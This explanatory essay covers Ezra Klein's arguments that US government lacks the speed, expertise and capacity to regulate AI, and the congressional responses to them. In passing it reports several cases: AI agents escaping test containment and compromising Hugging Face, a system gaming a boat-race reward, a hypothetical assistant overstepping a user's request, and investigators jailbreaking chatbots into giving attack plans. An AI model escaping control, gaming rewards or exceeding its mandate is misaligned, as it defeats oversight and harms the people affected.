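# Ezra Klein on AI regulation and the government's lack of capacity

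## What does Ezra Klein mean when he says government is not ready for AI?

Ezra Klein, an American policy journalist, has argued since early 2023, in print and on his podcast, that artificial intelligence is advancing faster than government can understand it, make rules for it or put it to public use. Klein founded Wonkblog, a policy section of The Washington Post, then co-founded the news site Vox and was its editor in chief. In 2021 he joined The New York Times as an opinion columnist, and he hosts his podcast, The Ezra Klein Show, there. He published *Abundance* with the journalist Derek Thompson in 2025.

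A few terms recur in that argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do, which depends on staff, skill, money, legal authority and speed.

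Klein argues that institutions move too slowly for AI, that officials do not know enough about it, and that government has trouble carrying out even what it has decided to do. He has argued the point about speed at length in his own words. On expertise and execution, he relies more on people he has interviewed, above all Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI.

### Speed

The argument about speed goes back to Klein's column *This Changes Everything* (2023), published on 12 March 2023, two days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Klein asked readers to suppose that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was right to call AI more profound than electricity or fire. He wrote that people expect tomorrow to resemble today and are nearly always right, but that he no longer trusted that expectation over 10 or 20 years. He quoted Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought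 that going from AI with a large impact to an "unrecognizably transformed world" would probably take years, and possibly months, but not decades.

Klein compared the moment to the start of the Covid pandemic. For some weeks it was clear that lockdowns were coming, yet daily life went on as normal, and then policy had to change as fast as the virus spread. He suspects that this forced haste caused some of the pandemic's lasting political and social damage. In his account, human deliberation has a natural pace, and much goes wrong when people have no time for it. The comparison involves two risks that he does not separate, which are that a government responds too late and that it does harm by rushing to catch up.

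He concluded that humanity must either speed up its adaptation to AI or make "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow the technology down, and added that even doing both might not be enough. He understood that talk of slowing down had come to sound childish because companies race each other, the United States races China, and everyone cites the others' speed as a reason for their own. But the column contains no proposal for enforcing a slowdown and names no agency or law. It is about the pace of society as a whole and contains little criticism of the federal government in particular.

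In *My View on A.I.*, a podcast commentary released a week later, Klein (2023) described the present as a potentially brief interval before change accelerates far beyond what is safe for society. Later that year, he told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that he would prefer to slow AI down by requiring products to meet some standard before release, so that the delay would come from the difficulty of meeting it. He did not think "We're going to slow you down" was a winning political position.

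In the same interview he advised people with policy ideas to keep them "on the shelf, not in your drawer", where others can reach them. The advice fits the view that policy stays the same for long periods and then changes all at once. It also qualifies the complaint that government is slow. If institutions can move quickly in a crisis, much depends on whether anyone has prepared a policy for them to adopt.

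### Expertise

Klein sees a lack of expertise that extends beyond government officials to the people who build AI. "We do not understand these systems," he wrote in the 2023 column, "and it's not clear we even can." An engineer can explain in general terms that a model predicts the next word in a sentence, but the billions of arithmetic operations between input and output don't amount to an explanation a person could follow. Regulators who have to rely on the builders' account understand even less than the builders do.

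Klein had been spending time with those builders since he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018, and he found their culture hard to understand. He cited a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10 percent chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI, causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He admitted that he had often thought such people were "nuts". Officials without technical training have the same problem, since the people who know the most about the technology hold views that outsiders find hard to believe.

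The narrower claim, that officials knew too little to act, comes more from Buchanan than from Klein. In their March 2025 interview, Buchanan said that policymakers need some understanding of what they are doing, and why, before they act. He presented the AI Safety Institute, a federal body the Biden administration set up to test models, as a way to help later administrations manage the technology. Klein summarized Buchanan as saying that everything so far had been voluntary and that the administration had asked companies only to share safety data. On that account, the government depended on the companies for much of what it knew.

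The institute, the government's AI testing centre, has since changed its name twice, Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and is still part of the Commerce Department. Karen Kornbluh is a sharp critic of the Trump administration, and a new name does not by itself mean a loss of skill. One of her examples, however, shows that some parts of the government can test these systems well. Investigators for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as attackers and sought help from four leading chatbots. Each time, it took them under 12 hours to get usable plans for bombing a target and for sabotaging the electricity grid. On Klein's broader point about the builders, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors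 before its 2026 share offering that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

Officials also have to decide whom to believe. In October 2026 Klein interviewed David Robinson, who had led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documentation and had just resigned. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall considered Robinson more reliable than most narrators because he had joined the company in 2023 sceptical of both grand promises and predictions of doom, and had left unable to rule out catastrophe. Marshall also wondered whether Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions during his three years there. A government with too few experts of its own faces much the same choice between outsiders who have not seen the work up close and insiders who may have adopted the industry's view of it.

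### The Buchanan interview

The Times published the interview with Buchanan on 4 March 2025 under the title "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Klein opened it by treating AGI as likely to arrive within two to three years, and he told listeners who assumed otherwise that they needed to question that assumption. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long doubted the industry's forecasts, wrote a critical reply called *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*. He noted that Klein offered little support beyond what people in industry and government had told him and a good experience with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes research reports. Buchanan's forecast was a little looser. In Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes him as believing that transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade.

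The exchange most relevant to readiness began when Buchanan said that the Biden team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. Klein replied that this touched on something he found frustrating. He said that a conversation starts with the announcement that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history is two or three years away, but when someone asks what to do about it, "things get a little hazy". The administration had required almost nothing, yet investors such as Marc Andreessen had attacked it anyway, and Klein asked whether the policy debate was about anything more than the tone of the rhetoric. He also asked whether nobody had thought creatively enough or it was simply too early, but he did not commit himself to either explanation.

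Buchanan answered that a person can look at the trend lines and conclude that AGI is coming soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. The exception was export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. He considered them a good step on almost any assumption because they gained time. He left most other decisions to the next administration, to make as the technology arrived. His plea for humility is reasonable, but his answer supports most of Klein's complaint about readiness, since the White House's own specialist was confident of one early measure and had otherwise tried to build institutions for his successors.

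The problem of execution came up when the two men discussed the government's own habits. Klein called it "slightly damning" that the Biden administration had not used Claude to write its memos. He also raised a view then common around the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's project for cutting and reorganising federal agencies. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute summarises this view as the belief that, with superintelligent AI potentially near, someone will inevitably have to take the government apart and rebuild it. The institute says Klein was describing a general sentiment, which is not the same as endorsing DOGE's methods.

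Marcus objected to the remark about Claude because such a model is presumably a security risk, which would be a good reason to keep confidential memos out of it. The example therefore supports Klein's point less than he thought. An agency may be slow to adopt a tool because its procedures no longer serve a purpose or because they still protect something, and telling which requires knowing the agency.

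Klein already had a general theory of such failures. In their book, he and Thompson argue for an abundance agenda, in which government removes obstacles it created and builds more of what people need, chiefly housing, infrastructure, clean energy and innovation. Three days after the Buchanan episode, Klein recorded *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025) for Conversations with Tyler, where he and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed how the federal government might prepare for AGI and whether mass layoffs in government were justified.

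### Is the premise right?

Much of the urgency in Klein's argument comes from the forecast, and Marcus went straight for it. He agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, but he saw "almost zero chance" that it would come within two to three years. He named four abilities that AGI would need and that existing models lacked:

- applying abstractions to new cases, however unlike the training data those cases are
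- reasoning reliably over abstractions
- keeping track of individuals and their properties without making things up
- understanding complex grammar and meaning

He had drawn up the same list for a book published in 2001, and in his view nobody had since found a principled solution to any of the four problems on it. He thought they might all be solved at once, or AGI might prove impossible, but that slow, difficult progress was far more plausible. His more recent evidence included OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which he considered expensive and disappointing, and the smaller o1-mini, which still failed at multiplying very long numbers.

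Marcus also questioned the reliability of Klein's sources. He argued that AI companies need investors to believe AGI is close, and that they have persuaded many people in government who are not technical experts. Klein's own point about expertise then weakens his forecast, because if officials cannot judge the technology for themselves, their belief that AGI is coming adds little to what the companies already claim.

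Marcus had praised Buchanan for urging "intellectual humility" and had read the phrase as a rebuke to Klein's certainty about dates. Klein replied by email on that point, suggesting that Buchanan meant uncertainty about what to do. Marcus granted that Klein might well be right, and the line about the 14-point plan supports Klein's reading. Klein had already addressed hype in general in the 2023 column, where he asked whether AI was merely replacing cryptocurrency in attracting speculators and idealists, and decided that it was not. In his view, crypto was a story about an unlikely future that still needed some foothold in the present, whereas with AI people could see the future by looking closely at what already existed.

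AI's progress since March 2025 has weakened this objection to Klein more than the others. Newer models have replaced the ones Marcus relied on. Kornbluh reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the rate of improvement in Anthropic's models has roughly doubled, mainly because AI now does a larger share of the work itself. That casts doubt on Marcus's confidence that AI would not replace the best humans within a few years.

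The range of informed opinion has also moved. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagree about the odds that a burst of self-reinforcing progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the odds above 50 percent. Erdil puts them at around 20 percent, and this is a harder test than AGI. Klein's forecast now looks much more reasonable than Marcus allowed, but it has not yet come true. His two to three years end in March 2028 at the latest, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

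Marcus's policy advice has held up better than his forecast. Export controls and vast investments in infrastructure make the most sense if AGI is near and today's kind of model will lead to it. He wanted the government to hedge by funding research into other approaches, and he complained that Klein and Buchanan had hardly mentioned research.

Lee, who used to work for Klein, observed that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously and asked what that would mean. Faster progress does not answer his question. Klein had pressed Buchanan on the same point, so the objection applies mainly to the people whose warnings Klein was passing on. It also applies to Klein, because it is hard to judge whether government is unready without a standard for readiness. The question was still unanswered in late November 2026. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about the odds, but both said that civilisation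 needs a plan that actually makes sense.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects to basing arguments on the prospect of AGI. It argues that talk of AGI's approach makes the current course of AI look inevitable and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems already affect people's lives. It also argues that the US government was the industry's chief enabler under both Biden and Trump, and cites Klein's interview with Buchanan in support. For the technical part of its case, the institute points to a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The pace of improvement since then makes that survey weaker evidence than it was.

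The political part of the objection does not depend on any forecast, and here Klein is closer to the institute than its criticism suggests. In 2023 he himself attacked the fatalistic reasoning that treats AI development as inevitable and then uses that inevitability to justify going faster. But Klein takes the prospect of AGI as a reason for government to do more, while the institute expects that, in practice, it will draw attention and money towards the companies and away from harms that officials could deal with now. The record Klein and Buchanan discussed, of voluntary commitments at home and firm action mainly on chips, gives the institute some support.

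Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts that AI may transform society but denies that this makes it unprecedented. He and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In October 2026, Klein had Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show for the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*, where they discussed whether AI is a kind of alien mind or something close enough to past technologies that society already has a road map for it. Klein himself has tended to describe AI as alien. In the 2023 column, he likened its builders to people casting spells without knowing what would come through the portal.

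Narayanan's central argument is that an AI system's power depends on both the system and the environment in which people deploy it. He said in an earlier podcast interview, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), that "environment is something that we control". A very capable model cannot move a bank's money if nobody has connected it to the bank's payment system. Better test scores therefore do little to refute him. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) even told readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood the argument.

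If Narayanan is right, the argument about speed is much weaker, because institutions would have time to adapt as businesses and agencies gradually adopted AI. But the arguments about expertise and execution would be just as strong. Even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology like electricity, the government needs skilled staff and legal authority to decide which systems may have access to a power grid or a hospital's records, write those decisions into rules, and check that companies obey them.

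## Which rules does Klein want, and can Congress write them?

Klein gave his fullest list of AI rules in his April 2023 New York Times column, *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them*. He wrote that people in the industry kept telling him they were desperate for regulation, even if it slowed them down. They said competition was making them cut corners, and no company could slow to a safe pace on its own without becoming irrelevant. Klein did not claim to know exactly what Congress should do, but he named five priorities: interpretability, security, evaluations and audits, liability, and what he called "humanness".

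Klein came to the list after finding fault with two existing frameworks. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act would regulate systems by their use, with strict rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Klein thought this suited narrow systems but made little sense for a general model like GPT-4, which one customer may use to draft contracts and another to run a companion app. He also doubted that a general model would keep to its assigned use. In his example, someone asks an AI personal assistant for a table at a fully booked restaurant, and it causes a disruption that leads a third of the diners to cancel. OpenAI had already seen a harmless version of this when it rewarded a system for high scores in a boat racing game. The system circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race, because circling earned more points.

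European legislators later added duties for general-purpose models to the final Act, which addresses part of his criticism. He thought the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was, by contrast, so broad that no existing system came close to complying with it.

### The 2023 priorities

Klein was not sure anyone could achieve interpretability, the ability to explain why a model produces a particular output. He said he would not build a nuclear plant whose operators could not tell whether the core was about to blow up. He was unsure whether AI was like that, but he wanted society to decide the question, not a few hundred technologists. He thought companies should at least spend more on finding out whether interpretability is possible. Later that year he went further, telling 80,000 Hours he thought a political campaign could win an interpretability requirement strict enough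 to rule out every major system then on the market. In practice that would be a pause, although its supporters could defend it as a quality standard.

On security, Klein was thinking of theft. He wanted strong cybersecurity at any firm building systems above a certain size. It was ridiculous, he wrote, to block sales of advanced chips to China while simply hoping that every 26-year-old engineer at OpenAI took proper precautions. Rules against intruders would not have covered the best-known failure since then. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from their closed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI (2026)).

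Klein described the safety testing of 2023 as voluntary, opaque and inconsistent. He wanted the government to build institutions that could check models for bias, skill at scamming people and a tendency to copy themselves across the internet. His examples were the Federal Aviation Administration, which he credited with making plane crashes rare, and the Food and Drug Administration, which he called arguably too rigorous but very good at keeping unsafe products off the market. But after talking to some AI auditors, he was far from convinced that they understood the models well enough. He told 80,000 Hours that he feared "audit-washing", in which everyone treats a passed audit as proof of safety even though the auditors could not establish it. A model that kept learning after its release would be even harder to audit. He therefore wanted the government to start building this capacity well before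 he would trust its results.

He was more hesitant about licences for training the largest models. A licence seemed obvious to him if AI was like a secret weapon. If it was mainly a consumer product, a licence would favour companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had the lawyers and lobbyists to get through the process. He expected Congress to balk at protecting them from competition.

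Klein used the word "humanness" for how human an AI system should seem. He pointed out that companies choose whether to give a chatbot a sparkling personality or a dull one. He thought a livelier one could do both good and harm, and suggested fairly tight limits on the personalities companies could offer children. He also wanted very tight limits on making money from AI companions that manipulate what people buy.

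### Liability

Liability is a company's legal duty to pay for harm its product causes. American law, chiefly Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, largely exempts social media platforms from liability for what their users post. Klein expected people to want the same exemption for AI and thought it would be a mistake. Social media users write the harmful posts themselves, but an AI developer shapes most of what its model can do, and Klein questioned how much power a business has over a model it buys access to.

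Klein sees liability as the normal rule for consumer products and the exemption for online platforms as unusual. If he hits someone with his microwave, he told 80,000 Hours, the manufacturer owes nothing. If the microwave explodes because his four-year-old pounded on all the buttons at once, the manufacturer should pay, since it ought to have tested for that. He thought it would be crazy to hold OpenAI or Google responsible for everything anyone does with their models. He wanted the law to make them responsible for harm they could reasonably have predicted, prevented or tested for, with courts working out over time what "reasonably" means.

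Such a rule would change what a developer does before a release. The company would want a record of thorough red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, because a court might ask to see it. Klein imagined a lawsuit in which internal emails showed that staff thought a model was still too easy to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards), but leaders released it anyway to beat Google to market. The rule would appeal to a government short of experts because officials would not have to foresee every danger, and the people who know the model best would have a financial reason to look for its flaws.

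Suppose a developer could find and fix a weakness in its new model for $12 million. If it does nothing, there is a 1 percent chance that a criminal will exploit the weakness through a scheduling assistant that another firm has built on the model, shut down a chain of hospitals and cause $2 billion of damage. A developer that would have to pay for all the damage faces an expected cost of $20 million, so the repair is worthwhile. With an exemption like the one for social media, its expected cost is zero, so it has no financial reason to make the repair.

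Under less favourable assumptions, the developer has less incentive to make the repair. The hospitals may struggle to prove that the model caused the shutdown, particularly if their own software was out of date. If they would win only half the time, the developer's expected cost falls to $10 million, and it saves money by skipping the repair. The same happens if a court puts half the blame on the firm that built the assistant. A developer worth only $500 million can't cover $2 billion of damage, so its expected cost is at most $5 million. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power, and in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 it combined required insurance with a cap on the industry's liability. Klein's proposal has no equivalent, and liability is weakest against very large disasters, which worry him most.

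His standard works better for misuse. Developers know that users can jailbreak their models, so harm from a jailbreak is foreseeable. In 2023 Klein said that companies would be negligent to release models in their current form if those models could give real help with building a bioweapon, though he did not think they could. The Government Accountability Office recently got usable attack plans from four chatbots, which makes such a negligence claim much easier to imagine. The plaintiff would still have to show that the chatbot gave the attacker help that mattered, and the lawsuit would come after the attack.

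### Waiting for a disaster

Klein expected Congress to regulate AI after something went wrong, rather than adopt such a list on its merits. He told 80,000 Hours that someone would die, critical infrastructure would fail, or a huge scam would empty people's accounts, and a nervous Congress would then legislate using whatever ideas were at hand. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

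Klein therefore advised people to have ideas ready, and added that legislators must have reason to trust the people behind a proposal and some relationship with them. In his experience, policymaking on any given issue depends on very few people, perhaps seven. He was puzzled that friends who feared human extinction from AI often could not say who in Congress was working on it. They did not recognise the name of Ted Lieu, for example, a Democratic representative from California.

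Klein said the response would depend on the size of the disaster. Three days without electricity in Houston might bring safety rules for infrastructure but would not lead the government to nationalise AI, while a million deaths, he said, would change everything. He cited America's gun laws as an example of how the country responds to harm that kills a few people at a time. He also warned that public attention can turn a problem into a partisan fight and make legislation harder to pass, as it has with climate change and immigration.

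Fear can also produce bad rules. Klein suggested to Buchanan in 2025 that fear could stifle AI as it had stifled nuclear power. He thus uses nuclear power both to argue for caution and to warn against too much of it. By December 2025 he preferred to solve AI's problems step by step, which lowers the risk of one sweeping overreaction. But he had also told 80,000 Hours that policy never stays ahead of exponential progress, and a step-by-step approach works only if each step comes before the problem has changed.

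Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, has argued that early rules can lock in mistakes. Legislators have to choose definitions before anyone knows which ones will matter, and those definitions are hard to change once companies and agencies have organised themselves around them. Klein's own account of the European AI Act gives an example, as GPT-4 upset the act's categories within two years of the first draft. Klein still argued in the 2023 column that regulators should not be afraid of imperfect rules that slow a young industry. He wanted them to act before companies became "addicted to profits" and started to fight back.

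The two positions have since moved closer together. In a Times essay quoted in The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, Ball and Buchanan asked Congress to require that independent experts audit developers' safety claims under government oversight. This is close to Klein's third priority, and it would put fewer technical details into law than a fixed safety standard would. The Dossier considers it a gift to Anthropic, which Buchanan advises. Its suspicion that large companies will benefit from the rules resembles Klein's objection to licensing, but audits can be useful even if a company gains from the requirement.

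### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 another gap in the law became urgent, over the government's own use of AI. Klein wrote about it that March in *The AI laden future we feared is already here*. In July 2025, Anthropic had agreed to integrate Claude into the military's operations under a contract that barred its use for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon came to see these limits as a company's attempt to control military operations. Talks broke down over a clause that stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to analyse commercial data in bulk. The government can obtain such data legally, so the analysis might not count as surveillance under the law, but Klein thought it could be a powerful way to watch Americans.

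The Pentagon switched to OpenAI, and Klein thought few people would have objected if it had stopped there. But Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and said no company working with the Pentagon could do business with it. Klein wrote that this would destroy Anthropic, because even Amazon and Nvidia would have to cut ties. He doubted Hegseth had the authority. Anthropic said the letter it received was narrower, covering only the use of its products in defence contracts. The military was still using Claude in the Iran war, which made it hard to present the model as a grave danger.

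Klein tried to give each side its best case. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use". He argued against this that the administration often broke the law, that the meaning of a law is often in dispute, and that Congress had written the existing laws before AI could assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He added that Hegseth would, in practice, decide what was lawful. For the government, he argued that voters had elected the administration, that its officials answer to the public more than chief executives do, and that a private company has no right to overrule voters even if they choose badly.

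Hegseth's defenders also argued that Claude makes ethical judgments and might one day obstruct an administration it considered dangerous. Klein responded by asking whether a Democratic president elected in 2028 could ban Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, for the same reason.

Klein had no easy answers, but he was certain that the government should not use its power to destroy a company for sticking to a signed contract. He wanted Congress to write clear laws on how the federal government, especially the national security agencies, may use AI. He suspected that many parts of government should not use it at all. He had been less cautious a year earlier, when he criticised the Biden White House for not writing memos with Claude.

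LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* agrees that Congress should settle many of these questions but points out that legislation cannot settle them all. Deploying an AI system in government involves many choices that affect safety and constitutional rights, and Congress cannot anticipate every one, so even clear laws would leave much to officials' judgment.

Klein was not optimistic that Congress would act. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, told him it had not done so because her colleagues did not understand AI and many were afraid to take a stand now that the industry was spending heavily on politics. More staff and better advice would help senators understand AI but would do little to ease their fear of a well-funded opponent.

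### Congress after the breach

Six months later, events put the disaster prediction to something like a test. By late August 2026, LawAI notes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. Company leaders were publicly warning about the dangers of their own technology. There was no shortage of proposals either: Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several with sponsors from both parties:

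- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that address whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Their bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess dangers such as loss of control.
- Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

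None had enough support to pass. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. President Trump called the danger a "hoax". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote, citing the tight timetable and other priorities. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 House Democrats had asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. The House instead went home early and was not due back until after the November elections, according to *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). At the end of September, Johnson joined Trump and AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White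 House* (2026).

So far the prediction has failed in Washington. Klein could reply that the breach was too small, and his remark about gun laws allows for that. But if every failure to act can be explained that way, the theory is little help in predicting when a law will pass. State laws are a bigger problem for the theory, because California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on frontier AI by September, and the first two had done so in 2025, well before the Hugging Face breach. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Klein's warning that attention does not lead directly to action has held up better than the prediction.

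### Capacity or will?

The events of September suggest that political will was the main obstacle to passing a law. Members had bills to consider, but the leaders who controlled the schedule chose not to hold votes. Hawley said that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to put it on a firmer footing. Lack of expertise explains some of the delay. Merve Hickok, who runs an AI policy research group with Marc Rotenberg, told a House committee in March 2023 that government did not have the expertise to manage such rapid change. But Congress can hire advisers or hold hearings when it lacks expertise, and the House chose to leave instead of doing so.

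The elections shifted political will toward regulating AI. Democrats won both chambers, and *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Both measures are on Klein's 2023 list.

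Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado complained in a letter to the two candidates (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and proposed a select committee with the power and resources to keep up with AI. Klein had told 80,000 Hours that strong legislation was more likely to come from a special committee already working with little publicity than from a heated public fight. Hickok and Rotenberg would probably object to the lack of publicity, because they think Schumer wasted an opportunity in 2023 by doing much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors.

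Congress had still not passed any of these bills by early December. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are debating how to set up guardrails in the next Congress, which begins in January. They could hold as many as 56 seats, by Hickenlooper's count, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. A compromise might also weaken the rules that already exist. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have suspended state laws for three years in return for federal rules that, a safety group complained, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

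The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, has published an argument that existing law would suffice. Trump says the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, though he uses this as a reason for Congress to stay out. Tech Policy Press, by contrast, has published a call for a new expert agency. Klein's views on liability put him partly on the side of existing law, because courts already know how to handle negligent manufacturers. But while a court can punish a company for a careless release, it has no staff to test a model beforehand, and Klein's comparisons with the aviation and drug regulators put him closer to those who want an agency.

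The government's lack of capacity would become the main problem as soon as Congress acted. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would need people who can recognise a model that might escape human control. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, Homeland Security officials would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to shut down a system that hospitals and banks depend on. A determined majority could pass either bill in a week, but the government would need much longer to find the people to carry it out.

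## What does Klein want government to build, and how does "Abundance" fit in?

In *Abundance*, Klein and Thompson write about governments that decide to build something and then can't get it built. They put much of the blame on procedures that liberals added over half a century, mostly for good reasons. Lawmakers required environmental reviews after highways cut through city neighbourhoods and factories poisoned rivers. Cities attached conditions to public contracts to prevent corruption and help small firms. Each rule is easy to defend, but together the rules let so many people delay construction that homes, railways and power lines cost far too much or never get finished. Klein and Thompson want liberals to judge a government by its results, such as the number of homes completed, and to stop treating money spent or steps followed as success.

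One of their cases is Tahanan, a San Francisco building with 145 studio flats for people who had been homeless for a long time. Its developers finished it in three years for less than $400,000 a flat, while similar projects in the area often take twice as long and cost nearly twice as much. They used factory-made modules, and a large private donation let them avoid the conditions that come with city money, including a rule favouring small local contractors. This is only one building, with an unusually generous donor, and the rules it avoided do help some people, but a city that wants cheap housing has a problem if developers can build faster and for less money without its funding.

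At a May 2026 conference held by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, California Governor Gavin Newsom credited Klein and the "abundance mindset" with helping the state move faster on housing. Newsom had threatened to veto the budget unless legislators passed a package of housing bills, according to Rev's transcript, *CAP Ideas Conference*.

AI plays only a small part in the book. Klein and Thompson open with an imagined 2050 in which AI has made workers productive enough to shorten the working week, and people share the profits from AI because it draws on humanity's collective knowledge. The chapters on invention and deployment matter more for Klein's later proposals, because there he and Thompson argue that a discovery does little good until someone tests it, manufactures it and gets it to the people who need it.

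### More drugs to test, but no more medicines

Klein applied this reasoning to AI in his 2025 interview with Buchanan, saying that if AI multiplies the number of promising drugs, clinical trials become the bottleneck. He gave more detail in a conversation with the broadcaster Chris Hayes at the May 2026 conference. Researchers already struggle to find enough people for phase three trials, the large final tests before approval. Klein would connect electronic health records so that researchers could find everyone in the country with a given condition and tell them about a trial that might help. He said the United States already does this for a few diseases, and that it has greatly sped up drug development for some cancers.

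Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose 20 drugs a year are ready for phase three, each trial needs 1,000 patients, and hospitals can enrol 10,000. Researchers can test ten of the drugs, and if half work, patients get five new medicines. If AI raises the number of drugs ready for testing to 200, researchers can still test only ten and patients still get five medicines, while 190 drugs go untested instead of 10. AI might also help researchers choose better candidates, so that eight of the ten succeed, but the total can't exceed ten unless more patients enrol. If better health records doubled enrolment to 20,000, researchers could test 20 drugs, and patients would get ten new medicines at the old success rate or 16 at the new one.

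In a February 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?*, Klein told Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that good policy ideas were not scarce and that the hard part was getting them through the political system. More intelligence could therefore give a country more good ideas without making it better at carrying them out.

AI could also add to the obstacles. Klein mentioned a system that reads the documents for a proposed building and writes sophisticated objections to it, work that used to require an expensive law firm. Clark replied that Anthropic's customers had greatly cut the time they needed to prepare the paperwork for new drug candidates. In both cases, documents reach a public office faster, and the office needs more capacity to deal with them.

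### The public agenda

Klein has been asking since 2023 what the public wants from AI. That April, he interviewed Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in The Ezra Klein Show's *What Biden’s Top A.I. Thinker Concluded We Should Do* (2023). The show billed the episode partly as a discussion of a "public option" for AI development. In July, he devoted another episode, *A.I. Could Solve Some of Humanity's Hardest Problems. It Already Has* (2023), to building AI that solves hard problems instead of imitating people. But when he spoke to Clark almost three years later, he still saw "zero agenda for public AI".

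Klein published his own outline on 31 May 2026 in the Times column *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands*, which the San Juan Daily Star reprinted as *There’s something else we should be worrying about*. He wrote that public debate focuses on preventing AI's harms, which he considers essential, but rarely addresses how AI could benefit people. He argued that companies will pursue whatever is already profitable, so the public has to decide what it wants and then supply the data, money and compute.

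His boldest and most tentative idea is that "perhaps there should be at least one frontier-level model under direct public control." The term "public option" comes from health policy, where it means a government insurance plan people can choose instead of a private one. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024) had already described an AI version, in which federally funded models would compete with commercial ones and companies would have to match or beat them on price, quality and ethical standards. The government would also make the design decisions about training and deployment, giving voters some influence over them. Klein told Hayes that the government already runs libraries alongside private bookshops and could run clusters of AI chips too.

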